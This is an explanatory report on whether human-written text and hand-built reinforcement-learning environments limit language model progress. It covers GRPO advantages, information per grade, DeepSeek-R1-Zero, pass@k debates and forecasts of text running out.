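# Human-written text and hand-built task environments as limits on language model progress

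## What do training text and task environments each supply to a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Developers train one in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, most of which people wrote for one another. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. This second stage needs a task environment, which is a setting where the model can act and observe the results, such as a computer with a faulty program on it. People still design many of these environments and their checks.

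Training text and task environments both take human work, so a shortage of either might hold models back. A single, open-ended "environment for everything" might also, in principle, replace both. Judging either idea requires knowing what each input contributes to training.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides the complete recipe and data for a family of models, so the amounts of text and tasks used can be compared. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (the small units of text defined below), and reinforcement learning used about 105,000 task prompts. For the largest model, pretraining and its extensions took roughly 47 days on the team's computing cluster, and everything afterwards took about nine days.

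### Learning from text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short chunks, often a word or part of a word. The model reads the tokens in order and, at each position, gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows. For a text of N tokens x₁, …, x_N, the next-token loss is

L = −(1/N) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

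that is, the average, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. If the model gave the true token a probability of one half, that position adds 0.69 to the sum (using natural logarithms). At a probability of one in a hundred it adds 4.61. Each update shifts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that lowers the loss.

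Every token of text provides a training signal, because the text itself shows which token the model should have predicted. A page of a thousand tokens provides about a thousand prediction problems, and nobody has to mark them. The problems are also very mixed, since predicting the next token of a court ruling requires different knowledge from predicting the next token of a Python file. Some tokens provide more signal than others, and there is almost nothing to correct where the model already gives the true token a probability close to one.

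In this loop, the model predicts what an author wrote next, good or bad, but gets no feedback on whether a program of its own would run. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds that a fixed body of data cannot adjust to the learner. Material that is too hard can destabilise training, and material that is too easy soon stops helping.

### Learning from attempts

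Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues trained an openly available model to repair real Python projects (*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

1. The trainer picks a batch of tasks. Each task holds a bug report from GitHub (a site where programmers share code), a copy of the project with the bug still in it, and a set of tests.
2. The model makes ten separate attempts, called rollouts, at each bug. Within a rollout it issues a command, reads the output and issues another. It may list files, open one, change some lines or run the program, until it submits a repair or runs out of turns.
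3. A grader runs the tests on the repaired code and gives the rollout a score.
4. The trainer compares the ten scores for the same bug and works out how much better or worse than average each rollout did.
5. An update to the weights makes the tokens of the better rollouts more likely and those of the worse ones less likely. The changed model then starts on the next batch.

The grader in step 3 usually combines two kinds of unit test, meaning a small program that checks one piece of behaviour. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, describe both. Fail-to-pass tests reproduce the bug, so they fail on the original code and should pass after a correct repair. Pass-to-pass tests already succeed and must go on succeeding, which catches repairs that break something else. The score is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. (Golubev and colleagues also subtract a penalty when a rollout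 takes too many steps.)

The starting model in the Golubev experiment solved 11% of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark. Training it to imitate its own successful attempts raised this to 20%, and the loop described above then raised it to 39%.

Training in a task environment gives a model less feedback per token than pretraining does. Rollouts for the Olmo 3 reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Pretraining on that much text would correct the model's prediction at every token, whereas a pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit of information about the whole rollout. The basic method applies that result equally to useful and wasted commands. But no existing text could supply the information in that result, because it depends on what happened when this particular model acted.

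The two loops use similar mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, writes supervised training and reinforcement learning as one formula, in which the direction that makes each token more likely is multiplied by a weight and the results are averaged. In supervised training on chosen examples, which uses the next-token loss, the weight is always 1. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the tokens itself, and the weight depends on the score, so it can be negative. People therefore supply the tokens for supervised training, but for reinforcement learning they supply the means of producing and judging them.

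### Comparing attempts within a group

Step 4 most often follows group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Older methods trained a second network to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO does without one by using the other attempts at the same task as the yardstick. If G rollouts earn scores r₁, …, r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G)/G

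Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug and two pass. The average score is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Ettinger et al. and Song et al. both omit this division because it gives extra weight to tasks that the model almost always or almost never solves. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), on controlling robots, still uses groups of eight, with 16 tasks per round.

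If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every score equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the task contributes nothing to the weight update, however long the rollouts were. Bay and Yearick (2026) quantify this for pass-or-fail scores in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. With k successes among G attempts, the original GRPO update points from the failed attempts towards the successful ones, and its size scales with √(k(G − k))/G. For eight attempts, this factor is 0.50 at an even split, 0.33 with a single success, and 0 when all attempts have the same result.

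If the model solves a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all G attempts in a group succeed or all fail is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For a task that the model solves 2% of the time, the chance that every attempt fails is about 85% with eight attempts and still about 27% (0.98⁶⁴) with 64.

Silent groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with existing records of how often Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, succeeded in 64 tries. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal, and with groups of 64, 17%. The model had either always succeeded or always failed on about 11% of the problems, and for those a larger group would make no difference. These figures are for one fixed model. As a model improves during training, easy tasks waste more groups, because mixed groups become all correct.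 In Bay and Yearick's small simulated run, the silent share climbed towards 100%.

How long a task stays useful therefore depends on the model, so developers filter tasks by how often the model solves them. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, the team removed prompts that the model already solved more than 62.5% of the time. The training software for the larger model discards groups of attempts with identical scores and draws replacements. Song and colleagues found that most of their bugs were either always or never solved, and kept only those solved in some attempts for supervised training.

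Some methods can extract a training signal from a group of answers that all receive the same score. *VeriGate* (2026) uses a second grader, which scores individual reasoning steps, only when the check on the final answer gives no signal. With this change, the share of prompts stuck at zero fell substantially faster. The task remains usable, but somebody has to train the second grader and trust its scores. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses a simpler method, which adds artificial failures to an all-correct group. Each added failure increases the advantages, which would otherwise be zero, but larger advantages did not lead to better performance.

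### What counts as an environment

Developers use the word "environment" loosely, for anything from a single problem to a whole simulated office. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, define it as an executable set of rules, E = (S, A, T, O, Ω, Y). In the bug-fixing case:

- S, the states, covers everything that can be true of the machine: its files, its code and its running processes.
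- A is the set of actions open to the model, here the commands it may issue.
- T, the transitions, fixes how each command changes the state.
- O is the set of possible observations, and Ω is the rule that determines which of them the model receives. It sees the printed output of a command and never the whole machine.
- Y is the set of signals that come back, such as test results or a notice that the session has ended.

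A task x = (g, c, ρ₀, v) consists of a goal g (such as repairing a bug), constraints c (such as a limit of 150 turns), a starting state ρ₀ (such as a particular copy of the project) and a verifier, or grader, v that determines success. The same environment can support any number of tasks.

Li and colleagues follow the usual convention in reinforcement learning theory and define the environment to include the reward function. Read strictly, this definition makes every bug with its own tests a new environment, so a count of environments means little. Zhang and colleagues' definition is more useful for asking what is scarce, because it separates the rules from what one can ask for under them.

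It also separates three ways to get more practice. The first is to collect more attempts at existing tasks, for example by attempting each bug fix 64 times instead of ten. The second is to add tasks under the same rules, such as a thousand more bug reports that call for the same commands. The third is to add environments, and only this is environment scaling in the strict sense. Zhang and colleagues cite EnvScaler, a system that writes programs to create new sets of tools, each with its own actions and rules of use. Its environments offer about 19 actions on average.

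They count two environments as one if no way of probing them would produce different records of observations, actions and signals, however different the underlying code. Song and colleagues drew on about 13,000 container images, which are sealed copies of a computer system with a project installed. The model works on all of them through the same basic tools (run a command, edit a file, submit), so on this definition they are arguably one environment with many starting states, though an engineer might well call each image an environment.

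Zhang and colleagues argue that agents need to encounter many different rule sets to cope when the rules change. Theirs is a position paper, and experiments are needed to determine how far practice under one set of rules carries over to another. They concede that a product that works under stable rules may need only more tasks, and that careful human design is often the fastest way to a good environment.

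### What people contribute

Four human contributions run through both loops, and a method that removes one of them may lean harder on another.

| Contribution | In the bug-fixing case | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The pretraining corpus, and the bug reports themselves | Writers of all kinds; users and programmers |
| Environment rules | The commands, the turn limit, what the model gets to see | Engineers who build the training system |
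| Choice of tasks | 7,249 bugs selected from 21,336 | Researchers, with help from automatic filters |
| Graders | Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests | Mostly the projects' own programmers |

In *The Training Grounds*, a blog post on environments for language models, Lee (2026) uses a finer division, with separate entries for the software that connects the model to its tools, the handling of stored state, and settings such as turn limits. This report groups all three under environment rules.

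Small decisions about an environment's rules can matter a lot. Early in Song and colleagues' reinforcement learning, about 20% of rollouts ran out of time or turns before the model submitted anything, and so scored zero. When the team tested the code those rollouts had left behind, 24.3% of them had fixed the bug, which meant training was penalizing correct work. The team changed the rule so that the system submits whatever code exists when the budget runs out, for half credit. They also blocked two commands that display a project's history, because the history might contain the official fix.

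Choosing tasks and checking graders takes similar care. Golubev and colleagues ran the tests for each candidate bug 50 times and discarded bugs whose tests gave inconsistent results. Tests are only one kind of grader. The Olmo 3 team graded mathematics tasks with a program that compares mathematical expressions, and open-ended conversation with another language model that scored each answer between 0 and 1.

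All four entries in the table have already been automated to some degree. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports about 10 trillion machine-generated tokens in the pretraining mix of an open model family, and Lee puts the average cost of one kind of automatically generated task at about four dollars per environment. For many of its coding tasks, the Olmo 3 team had models write both a solution and the tests, then kept the problems whose solution passed more than 80% of the tests and deleted the tests it failed. People still chose the original problems and the 80% threshold, and the models that wrote the tests had learned from text.

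### What it means for an input to be a bottleneck

Text, environments, tasks, graders and computing power are complementary inputs, so having more of one usually makes adding more of another more useful. The bottleneck is the input whose increase would raise capability most, given the current supply of the others.

Olmo 3's training gives an example of a bottleneck, though one that limited speed rather than capability. In one of the main reinforcement learning runs, each step needed about 1,000 seconds to generate rollouts and 125 seconds to update the weights. The two processes ran side by side, so a step took about 1,000 seconds. Doubling the speed of generation would have halved that time, while doubling the speed of the updates would have saved nothing. Generation would have remained the bottleneck until it was eight times faster. The model kept improving throughout the run despite this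 bottleneck.

A bottleneck can also shift as a model improves. According to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a small reasoning model, even a coarse grader gives useful signal while the model is weak. Once the model solves most tasks, small grading errors and incomplete tests can outweigh the useful signal that remains. Further training then helps little until someone improves the tasks or the graders.

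Most of these inputs can partly replace one another, unlike the two halves of an Olmo 3 step. A shortage of one therefore rarely stops progress, but it makes each gain take more resources. In the earlier example of tasks that a model solves 2% of the time, every attempt fails in 85% of groups of eight, and those groups give no training signal. Running 64 attempts per task cuts that share to 27% but takes eight times as many rollouts. Better pretraining that raised the success rate to 20% would cut it to 17% with the original eight attempts. If the success rate is exactly zero, however, extra attempts don't help, and the developer has to find better text, easier tasks or a grader that gives partial credit.

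## Why does reinforcement learning on language models start from human text?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that a model already makes, and a model with random weights makes almost none worth strengthening.

If a model chose uniformly among 50,000 tokens, and the task had one correct answer ten tokens long, the chance of producing it would be 1 in 50,000¹⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴⁷. At a billion attempts per second, the first success would take about 10³⁸ seconds on average, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Even if the task accepted a trillion different ten-token wordings, the chance would be about 1 in 10³⁵. Every group of rollouts would fail, so the weights would never change.

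Pretraining makes sensible continuations likely. If a pretrained model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, given the ones before it, it produces a whole ten-token answer about once in 1,000 tries. At 0.8 per token, it succeeds about once in nine tries, and about 60% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one success.

Some graders check only a short final answer, such as a whole number that fits in one token. A random model would produce the right number about once in 50,000 tries, often enough for training to reward it. But the reward would teach the model to repeat that number without teaching it how to work out the answer.

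### How much information a grade carries

Even when successes are common, a pass-or-fail grade contains little information. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, compares it with pretraining. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes about 16 bits, so that is the most a model can learn from each token of text. Once a model has learned how common each token is, it can gain about 11 bits per token. Ord estimates that this falls to about 3 bits late in pretraining, when the context makes most tokens predictable.

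For a pass-or-fail grade, the limit follows from the formula for binary entropy. If the model succeeds with probability p, the grade carries on average

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. The slope of this curve is log₂((1 − p)/p), which is zero only at p = ½, and there H = 1. So a grade never carries more than one bit on average, and it carries less when the task is too easy or too hard: 0.72 bits at a 20% success rate and 0.14 at 2%. For the random model above, it carries about 10⁻⁴⁵ bits, so the exploration problem is the extreme case of the same limit.

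The formula doesn't depend on the length of the attempt, so a reasoning attempt of 10,000 tokens yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than late pretraining. Ord guesses that a long software task may take a million tokens, which would yield about three million times less per token than late pretraining. Grading more attempts raises the total only in proportion, to at most k bits for k attempts at one task.

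Ord notes that these figures are upper limits. A model may fail to absorb much of the information in a text. However, a grader that gives partial credit or scores intermediate steps can provide more than one bit per attempt. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits this way.

Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether a repair worked is nearly always relevant to learning to repair code, while much of the information in a web page concerns details like the exact wording of a casual comment. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) argues that imitating a text requires a model to absorb all its details, useful or not, whereas the reward separates the useful part from the noise. It hypothesizes that this cleaner signal lets reinforcement learning work while changing very few weights.

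Ord's count makes it puzzling that reinforcement learning has worked so well. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), whose author had at first accepted the argument, describes the same puzzle. Ord's best guess is that because reinforcement learning provides less information, it improves a narrower range of skills. It makes a model very good at the tasks it practises, while pretraining improves thousands of skills that nobody had in mind. How far practice carries over to other kinds of task is an experimental question, which a later section covers.

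### AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, started from random weights. It learned Go without any human games and became far stronger than the best human players.

Go avoids both of the problems above. A player has at most a few hundred legal moves, and the rules determine a winner, so even random play produces a graded result. AlphaGo Zero also played against itself. Two equal players each win about half their games, so at every level of skill each result provides close to one bit of information, the maximum for a win-or-loss grade. Language tasks have vastly more possible moves and no rules that determine a winner. When the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, tried to adapt the tree search used in Go programs, they had to cap how far it could branch because there were so many possible moves. The search then tended to get stuck on mediocre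 solutions.

Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), in *Sweatshop data is over*, compare AlphaGo Zero with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. AlphaGo Zero used more training compute but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and write code. They attribute the difference mainly to training data. Their company builds training environments, so it profits if developers accept that the choice of environment matters this much. The two systems also differed in design, and a network that outputs Go moves could not have written an essay whatever data it was trained on. Still, the comparison shows that extensive practice in one environment does not necessarily produce general ability. AlphaGo Zero could learn without human examples because people had already supplied a small, complete set of rules.

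### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero did without

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known attempt to remove human examples from the training of a language model's reasoning. Developers usually show a model worked solutions before reinforcement learning starts. The DeepSeek team skipped that step because they suspected that human solutions would restrict what the model tried, and that they often leave out the checking and rethinking that help solve a problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a method in which the model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and simple rules rewarded a correct final answer and the requested layout, but not the reasoning in between. During training, the model's first-try accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches.

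The model had still been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning began. According to the DeepSeek team, that text included a great deal of mathematics and code, which enabled the base model to produce plausible candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Its starting score was 15.6%, and on a problem with that success rate, about 93% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success.

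This run had 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each. By Ord's figures, the grades for correctness carried at most 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte, while the pretraining text, at 3 bits per token, carried about 5.5 terabytes, roughly eight million times as much. Such a large gain in score from less than a megabyte of grades suggests that the model already had most of what it needed, and also that a well-chosen bit can have a large effect.

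The DeepSeek team's failures support the first of these conclusions. Early experiments with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models repeated themselves instead of reasoning better. The team concluded that the method needs a large base model. However, the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a 7-billion-parameter model, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, that reached 56.4% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning directly from its base, so size alone cannot explain the early failures.

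Another worry is that the base model had learned to reason from other AI systems, since some of the web pages in its training text contained answers written by OpenAI's models. To test this, the DeepSeek team repeated the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first commercial reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. This was much lower than the score in the original experiment, but the gain did not depend on copying another model's long reasoning.

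### New abilities or more reliable ones?

R1-Zero may have learned to solve problems its base model could not, or it may solve on the first try what the base model would have solved on the twentieth. Average scores cannot distinguish these explanations, so *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem with success rate p, expected pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If training raises p from 2% to 60%, pass@1 rises thirtyfold, but pass@256 was already 99.4% before training and can barely rise.

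Yue and colleagues compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a model find solutions more efficiently within limits set by the base model, and even narrows the range of problems it can solve.

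Lucky guesses could have produced this result, since wrong reasoning can end in the right number. To check, the team read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Of the 25 problems the base model had answered correctly, 24 had at least one sound chain of reasoning. The results followed the same pattern on code, where it is nearly impossible to pass a set of tests by guessing.

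By contrast, distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, did extend the range. The distilled model scored higher than its base model at every k. This suggests that text can be a source of new abilities, although here a machine wrote the text.

The first objection is that a model can learn to solve new problems even when the total number it can solve falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable, so the total fell. Some of the gains may be due to chance, since a problem with a success rate of one in 1,000 has a 77% chance of showing no success in 256 attempts.

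Longer training might also matter. Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning solved some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports part of each position. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved every one within 64 attempts, so training had only made the model more reliable on these problems. Short training mostly taught the model to format its answers properly, while sustained training also improved its reasoning modestly.

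### Building new skills from old ones

A cleaner test uses skills that no pretraining text could contain. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented functions that transform strings of letters, gave them meaningless names such as func_16, and taught a model to predict the output of each. They then hid the definitions and asked the model to predict the output of combinations, such as one function applied to the output of another.

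The model learned to combine functions when reinforcement learning included two-function problems, but not when it used only one-function problems. The skill extended to longer combinations absent from training. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts at the same problems did not teach it this skill. On one-function problems, and less clearly on two-function ones, the base model caught up with the trained model as k, the number of attempts per problem, grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. With three or more functions, the trained model kept a large lead. Yuan and colleagues argue that the earlier negative results came from testing on tasks where the base model already did well.

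Other experiments make this recipe look less dependable. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that learned two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero in most settings where a problem required a new strategy. That agrees with Yuan and colleagues' finding that practice on single skills is not enough. *Select and Improve* (2026) conflicts with the recipe more directly. Its model had the separate skills and practised combining them through reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts, but it improved only if it had first seen worked examples with two parts.

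Much of this disagreement may come from how far the practice tasks go beyond the base model's pretraining data. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) could control that distance because they generated all the training data themselves. They pretrained small models on arithmetic word problems that needed two to ten operations, then applied reinforcement learning at several levels of difficulty. They accepted a solution only if every step was right.

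- On problems of two to ten operations, training improved pass@1 but never pass@128, which reproduces Yue and colleagues' result.
- Practice on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42%.
- The gains vanished when the practice problems were much too hard.

They also varied how often the pretraining data used a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, reinforcement learning could not transfer the model's skill to it. At 1% it could, although those examples were only the simplest two-operation problems. Developers can also narrow the gap with mid-training, an extra round of next-token prediction on material close to the later tasks. With the same computing power, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%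 on the hardest problems.

The most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model new strategies comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model on made-up rules for rewriting strings, so that they could check every step it wrote. During pretraining, the model saw only single applications of a rule. It then had to reduce a long string to one symbol within 256 tokens, which was too few for a step-by-step solution to the harder problems.

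Given 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of the 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems of the hardest kind within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as rewriting "bae" as "a" in one step when one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a". Training the model only on its own successful attempts produced far more invalid shortcuts, because that method copies every step in those attempts, including any mistakes. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, also lowers the probability of steps that are common in failed attempts.

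The shortcuts appeared reliably only if the pretraining data included runs of several simplifying steps in a row. The same number of steps scattered through the data was not enough. Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar shortcuts in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on a task about simplifying logic circuits. In both cases the difficulty came from the token limit, so the experiments show models learning to do faster what they could already do. This is a gain in ability, but a narrower one than discovering a new kind of step.

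The dispute is partly about what it means for a solution to be "in" the base model. A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so strictly speaking it contains every possible solution. Yue and colleagues accept that unlimited random sampling would eventually find any of them. The practical test is whether a solution turns up within a feasible number of attempts. By that test, the 2026 results show that reinforcement learning can bring new solutions within reach, provided that the model learned the parts of those solutions in pretraining and the practice tasks are only slightly too hard for it.

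### The view that capability is mostly imitation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, holds that language models get their capabilities primarily from imitating human text. He includes their ability to pursue goals, since the text is full of people pursuing goals. His main argument is a thought experiment. Over thousands of years, people invented language, science and industry without anyone giving them new training data. Byrnes does not believe that billions of language models, sealed in a data centre without human data or help, could do the same. He would not count a new result as evidence against his view if a reader could understand it at once, because he regards such a result as within what the model had already learned. He considers a better test to be a body of ideas like linear algebra, which takes a newcomer weeks to absorb.

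Others reach a similar view by counting training signals, much as Ord does, or by arguing that acquiring concepts takes most of the effort and learning to use them takes comparatively little.

The best reply is that most of the improvement can come from a different source than most of the information. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only text that the model had written itself, and its AIME score still rose fivefold. The string-rewriting model learned to use steps that were absent from its pretraining data. If imitation means reproducing what is in the text, neither result is imitation. Byrnes could answer that both models were recombining familiar parts. Also, none of these experiments tests his sealed data centre, because people supplied the tasks and the graders in all of them.

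The controlled experiments show that reinforcement learning can start from a model that was not pretrained on human writing. Abdulsalam and colleagues, and Zhang, Neubig and Yue, pretrained models on program-generated text, and reinforcement learning then improved them. But people wrote the rules those programs followed, and the models could only rewrite strings or solve arithmetic word problems. Nobody has comparable rules for generating text about law, medicine or software engineering, so developers start from what people have written.

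## Is human text running out, and what can replace more of it?

Developers' demand for text is growing much faster than the supply. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each year web text grows by about 3%, while the computing power used for pretraining quadruples.

### The 2024 forecast

The best-known forecast comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the stock of public human text, and they revised the estimate in 2024. In the revision, they predicted that, on current trends, developers would be training on the entire usable stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. They calculated the revised size of the stock in four steps.

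1. Count the pages. Google's index held roughly 250 billion, though the 95% interval runs from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.
2. Convert pages to tokens. An average page had about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Those values multiply to 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each value gave a median of 510 trillion.
3. Remove poor text. Filtering experiments suggested that between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, is good enough to train on.
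4. Allow for repetition. Training on the same text several times is worth having three to five times as much of it.

The result was about 400 trillion "effective" tokens. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data*, a summary of the same work, gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. On the demand side, the largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years of that growth gives about 330 trillion. (The published projection also allows for limits on computing power.)

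An earlier version of the forecast predicted that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. By then, experiments had shown that well-filtered web pages could outperform hand-picked collections, which meant that much more text counted as usable. The 2024 version gave a window of 2026 to 2032, which the AI Index Report for 2026 still cites, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*.

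Demand for text is harder to check. The trend implies training sets of about 58 trillion tokens in 2026. The documented ones are far smaller: 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3 in 2024, 14.8 trillion for the base model of DeepSeek-R1 and up to 5.9 trillion for Olmo 3. But Villalobos and colleagues left GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their data because the developers did not publish the figures, and the largest training sets may well be undisclosed.

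The second-hand book trade is a more indirect sign of demand. In July 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 reported single orders of between 1,000 and one million books, and said booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months (*AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, "AI companies are buying up used books in bulk").

### Training on the same text again

The repetition step in the forecast relies on Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained about 400 models to find out what a repeated token is worth. They express the answer as effective data, D′, the amount of fresh text that would give the same result:

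D′ = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes over the text. R\* is a constant of about 15, fitted to the training runs.

- For four passes, R = 3 and D′ = U · (1 + 15 · (1 − e^(−0.2))) ≈ 3.7U. The model processes 4U tokens, so repetition wastes very little.
- For 40 passes, R = 39 and D′ = U · (1 + 15 · (1 − e^(−2.6))) ≈ 14.9U. The model processes 40U tokens, and most of the extra computing power buys nothing.

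However many passes the model makes, D′ never exceeds 16U.

A direct comparison supports the first figure. When a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, its loss on unseen text was only 0.5% higher than when it was trained once on 178 billion tokens.

The figure for 40 passes is too optimistic because the formula assumes that repeating text is at worst useless. In practice, repetition can cause models to overfit, meaning they memorize their training text and get worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that the formula badly underestimates the loss of some models, including ones trained for 44 passes, whose loss began to rise partway through training.

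Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text by finding how much fresh text would bring a model of the same size to the same loss. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as the same amount of fresh text. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. The 2023 formula predicts about 25 passes. Among the repeated runs that had a comparison, about a quarter ended up worse than a single pass over the same text, a result the formula cannot produce.

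They also found that repetition harms larger models sooner when the amount of text stays fixed. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with two billion. In their explanation, the damage depends on the number of extra passes divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter, which is lower for a larger model. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) likewise finds that each extra pass does more damage than the one before.

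These results do not change the forecast much. If repeated text is worth half as much as fresh text, five passes over a dataset are worth one pass over three times as much fresh text, and ten passes are worth 5.5 times as much. This is close to the three- to fivefold allowance that Villalobos and colleagues made. The 15-fold gain that the older formula suggested seems unachievable with ordinary training.

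### Spending more computing power on the same text

Kim and colleagues asked how good a language model a developer could train on a fixed amount of text if computing power were unlimited. They first trained models on 200 million tokens of web text with ordinary settings. More passes over the text and more parameters both helped at first but eventually made results worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters performed worse than one with 600 million.

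Two changes fixed this. One was to increase weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training and so discourages memorization. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount, and with it, larger models performed better again. The other was ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Models that start from different random weights may learn different patterns from the same text, and the average can reflect all of them.

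Kim and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two changes combined, if the number and size of the models were unlimited. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the ordinary recipe trained on 3.75 times as much text.

This would take an enormous amount of compute at full scale. Those five models had 35 parameters for every token of text. At the same ratio, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would require about 500 trillion parameters. Kim and colleagues compressed an ensemble of eight models into a single model an eighth of the size, keeping 83% of the gain, but this still requires training all eight models first.

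In their most practical result, they trained eight copies of an existing three-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text. The ensemble averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, slightly better than the 39.2% of a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the single model used its original developers' settings, and a smaller batch size alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

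Researchers disagree about whether such savings hold at larger scales. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves predict a constant advantage beyond that. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fits different curves to results from models of up to 600 million parameters, and predicts that computing power becomes a poorer substitute for text as models and datasets grow. More recently, *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) confirmed that averaging several models delays overfitting, again in small experiments.

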